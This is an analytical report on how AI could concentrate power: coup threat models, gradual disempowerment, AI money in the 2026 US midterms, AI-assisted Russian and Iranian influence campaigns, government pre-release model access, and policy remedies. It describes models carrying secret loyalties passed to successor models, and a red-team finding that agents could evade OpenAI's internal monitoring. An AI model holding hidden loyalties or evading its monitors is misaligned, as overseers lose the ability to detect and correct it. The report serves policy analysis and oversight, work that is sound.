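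In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a safeguard against coups by doing the work of people who might refuse to take part. They worry most about three things. A leader could insist on AI systems that obey him personally, even against the law. Somebody at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helps build. And a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

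Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each has a 98 per cent chance of cooperating, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. Real coups can survive some refusals, and people tend to copy each other, so a large group gives less protection than this calculation implies. AI could also make a coup harder if the systems refused unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to train and test them for this.

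No one is known to have taken over a country mainly with AI agents. The leads that outsiders can measure are only a few months long, but Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer could turn a small lead into a very large one by using its best model to speed up its own research. Even then, somebody would have to control the streets, and armies and police forces still consist of people. The argument is therefore a forecast about future AI and how far governments will automate their security forces.

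Many experts take the danger of AI centralizing power seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Those who rated "power centralization" gave it, on average, an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The average fell to 11 per cent if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5 per cent put power centralization among their three greatest worries from a list of 24 risks, which placed it second, behind weapons and cyberattacks.

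The 18 per cent estimate covers more than coups. Its category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of $100 billion (about 0.3 per cent of America's annual output), a million deaths or the collapse of democracy around the world would each count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, and the experts may have had different events in mind.

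The precautions helped less with concentrated power than with some other risks. For example, they cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by a reckless race between developers from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. One expert said concentrated power would persist because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

### Losing leverage without a coup

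*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose influence over governments and companies without anyone planning it. These institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of the work, they need people less. A firm that keeps its staff while rivals switch to cheaper AI may go out of business, and a government that restricts AI may worry about falling behind its neighbours. These changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that pay less in wages have more money for lobbying, and the laws they obtain may let them replace more workers.

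People would still have the vote, so a lot depends on whether political rights can survive without economic leverage. Oil states are a rough test, because a government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. This is mildly reassuring for established democracies, but even oil states need people to staff their armies and government offices, and AI might eventually replace many of those people too.

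Workers' share of American income has fallen, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the *International Business Times*, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half. But AI is only one possible cause, and a smaller share of income does not prove that workers have lost political influence.

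In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of them, across ten states, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

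Data centres need land, electricity and permits, so local voters control something the richest AI companies need. Voters may lose that control, because companies can build in other states or countries and Congress could override local rules.

Opposition to AI extends well beyond people who live near data centre sites, though they feel it strongly. In a May Gallup poll cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their own community. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Quinnipiac found in September that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia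 and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Most of these questions are about speed or danger, so they do not show how many people worry about who controls AI.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. A model may design a new drug in a day, but the drug will still have to go through clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

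If they are right, voters and lawmakers have time to respond before firms and governments no longer need most people. The slow spread of AI among American businesses supports their view. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose power gradually, so slow adoption may only make the process take longer.

Slow institutions are less protection against a coup, because plotters would need only the parts of the state they wanted to use to reorganise around AI, not the whole economy. However, Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that developers can yet turn a small lead into a huge one by automating research. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Agents do far better on tasks where success is easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may well do better.

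Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, in which case a would-be dictator would face opponents with similar tools. That availability depends on developers and governments continuing to release such models. Kapoor and colleagues do not think existing institutions will cope as they are. They call for serious reform and much more work on society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

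### Fake journalists and a front organisation

Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could also use large numbers of agents to spread personalised propaganda to voters or flood public consultations with comments. They add that ordinary citizens could use agents to draft policy proposals and run campaigns.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but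 their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

The parts that worked best seem to have relied on a plausible organisation or a byline in a real outlet. AI lets every side write comments with very little effort, and if each side posts a hundred times as many, none gets a larger share of readers' attention.

These two campaigns may not be typical, because OpenAI can catch only people who use its models, and it may miss some of them. Officials' denials and published articles indicate how far the campaigns reached, but nobody has shown that either one changed a vote.

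Domestic companies may have more influence than foreign propagandists. AP-NORC found that 21 per cent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. The owners of popular chatbots are therefore in a position a little like the Associated Press's in 1876, whether or not they take advantage of it.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Money from AI funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Donors to Leading the Future, the main industry group, included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, which wants stricter safeguards. A third camp wanted to make it embarrassing for politicians to take the AI industry's money. Gage describes how they did in November.

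| Group | What it wanted | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Politicians who stand up to the AI industry | All the candidates they opposed lost |

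The AI industry's largest spending in a competitive general-election race was in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two industry groups spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

Public First's results are the best evidence on how much the money mattered. The same network backed candidates of both parties, and they mostly won or lost with their party. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so national politics probably explains far more than AI spending does. The perfect record of the third camp is less impressive for the same reason, because nearly all its targets were Republicans. (It is usually given as 11 out of 11, but both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates.)

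Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favourable to AI. To learn much from that, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

By Gage's count, industry groups spent less than their opponents, $27.9 million against $44.4 million. Stan cites a different tracker with a somewhat higher total, $79 million. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, and much of what it spent in the general election went to safe seats. By White's figures, cryptocurrency groups such as Fairshake put most of their general-election money into competitive races and lost most of those races. The side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by 4 November, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes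 sideways* (2026).

Leading the Future did get the result it wanted in one Democratic primary for Congress, where it spent more than $8.1 million in June against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending may have replaced one critic with another.

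The losses could matter more for legislation than for the races themselves. Hashim thinks politicians will now fear the industry's money less, and expects a strong AI bill early in 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. The bill would still need President Trump's signature. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes, although Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. Voters can sincerely give that answer and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

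One bad election does not prove that wealth cannot buy rules. Companies can also lobby, hire former officials and win over a president, and these methods are harder to measure than advertising. Anthropic's money also raises a problem because strict rules might favor a large developer that can easily afford to comply. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called one proposal from Anthropic's chief executive "regulatory capture". A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also hurts its competitors, so the only useful test is whether the rule is good.

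### Governments decide who goes first

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers could not use them again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

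Such a system can check private power. A company that finds its model is good at hacking banks no longer decides alone whether to sell it, and officials get time to look for dangers the company missed or ignored.

It also makes the government one of the first to have each model. Officials gain little if they only test the models, but if the armed forces or intelligence agencies can also use them, 30 days is a useful lead, more than twice as long as selected users had with Gemini 4 Carbon. Heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about, and a president, unlike an AI company, already commands an army.

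Whether this is a real check therefore depends on who can see and overrule the government's decisions. For instance, a court could hear appeals, or Congress could receive the test results. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding the details in early November. On that evidence, the arrangement has limited what private companies can do but put few visible limits on the government.

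Rivalry with China gives the US government reasons both to control AI models and to avoid slowing American companies. It also limits what controls can achieve. When the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind, refusing to export an American one mostly makes foreign customers wait or sends them to a Chinese supplier. This could change if Chinese companies stop publishing their weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. The Chinese government is also extending its own control, and its planning agency said that month that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

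### Five proposals and what they would cost

Several proposals would reduce one of these dangers while making another worse.

Governments could pay for everyone to have an agent. Sharp and colleagues think publicly supported agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them. At the $20 a month that OpenAI charges for its cheapest Dots subscription, agents for about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $65 billion a year, though a government could probably get a discount. Each person would still have only one agent, while a large company can run thousands.

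Open weights make it harder for a small group to have sole use of a powerful model, and no company or government can take them back. Their main drawback is that criminals can keep them too. Sharp and colleagues point out that users still need computing power and engineers, so well-funded organisations benefit most. Open weights might even make one kind of coup easier, since a leader could retrain an open model to follow his illegal orders.

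Competition law could stop a few companies from controlling everything that agents need. Sharp and colleagues suggest that open standards and rules requiring systems to work together could weaken the chokepoints. Such remedies can be very slow. The Supreme Court did not rule until 1945, 78 years after the Associated Press's contract with Western Union, that the association could not let its members keep their competitors out. Breaking up the leading developers might also lead more companies to race each other, and the experts in the Delphi study considered a race almost as dangerous as concentrated power.

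Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties and check who inside a company can use its best models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) shows that outsiders can find real problems. Two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid notice. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning training runs. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

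Good audits require companies to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets, which gives spies more people to target. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may also be reluctant to criticise it. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. But Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so an annual audit could miss some models.

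In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a developer with a much stronger model be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He would combine this with compulsory outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. The wait targets the step that Davidson and colleagues fear most, in which a developer uses its lead to extend it. If the developer put the model on sale during the wait, everyone else would have it before the developer could use it to speed up its own research.

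The main drawback of a wait is lost time. If a much stronger model came out every 180 days, and work on its successor could not start without it, a 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to 255 days and slow progress by about 29 per cent. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model. It would still delay some advances in medicine and other fields that benefit from better AI.

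A developer that waited could also lose its lead to one that did not. In early December 2026, closed models were 93 days ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a developer with that lead made no progress while it waited, a 60-day wait would use up about two thirds of the lead and a 90-day wait nearly all of it. Developers' unreleased models may be further ahead. Rivals may also depend partly on copying the leader, in which case its wait would slow them down too.
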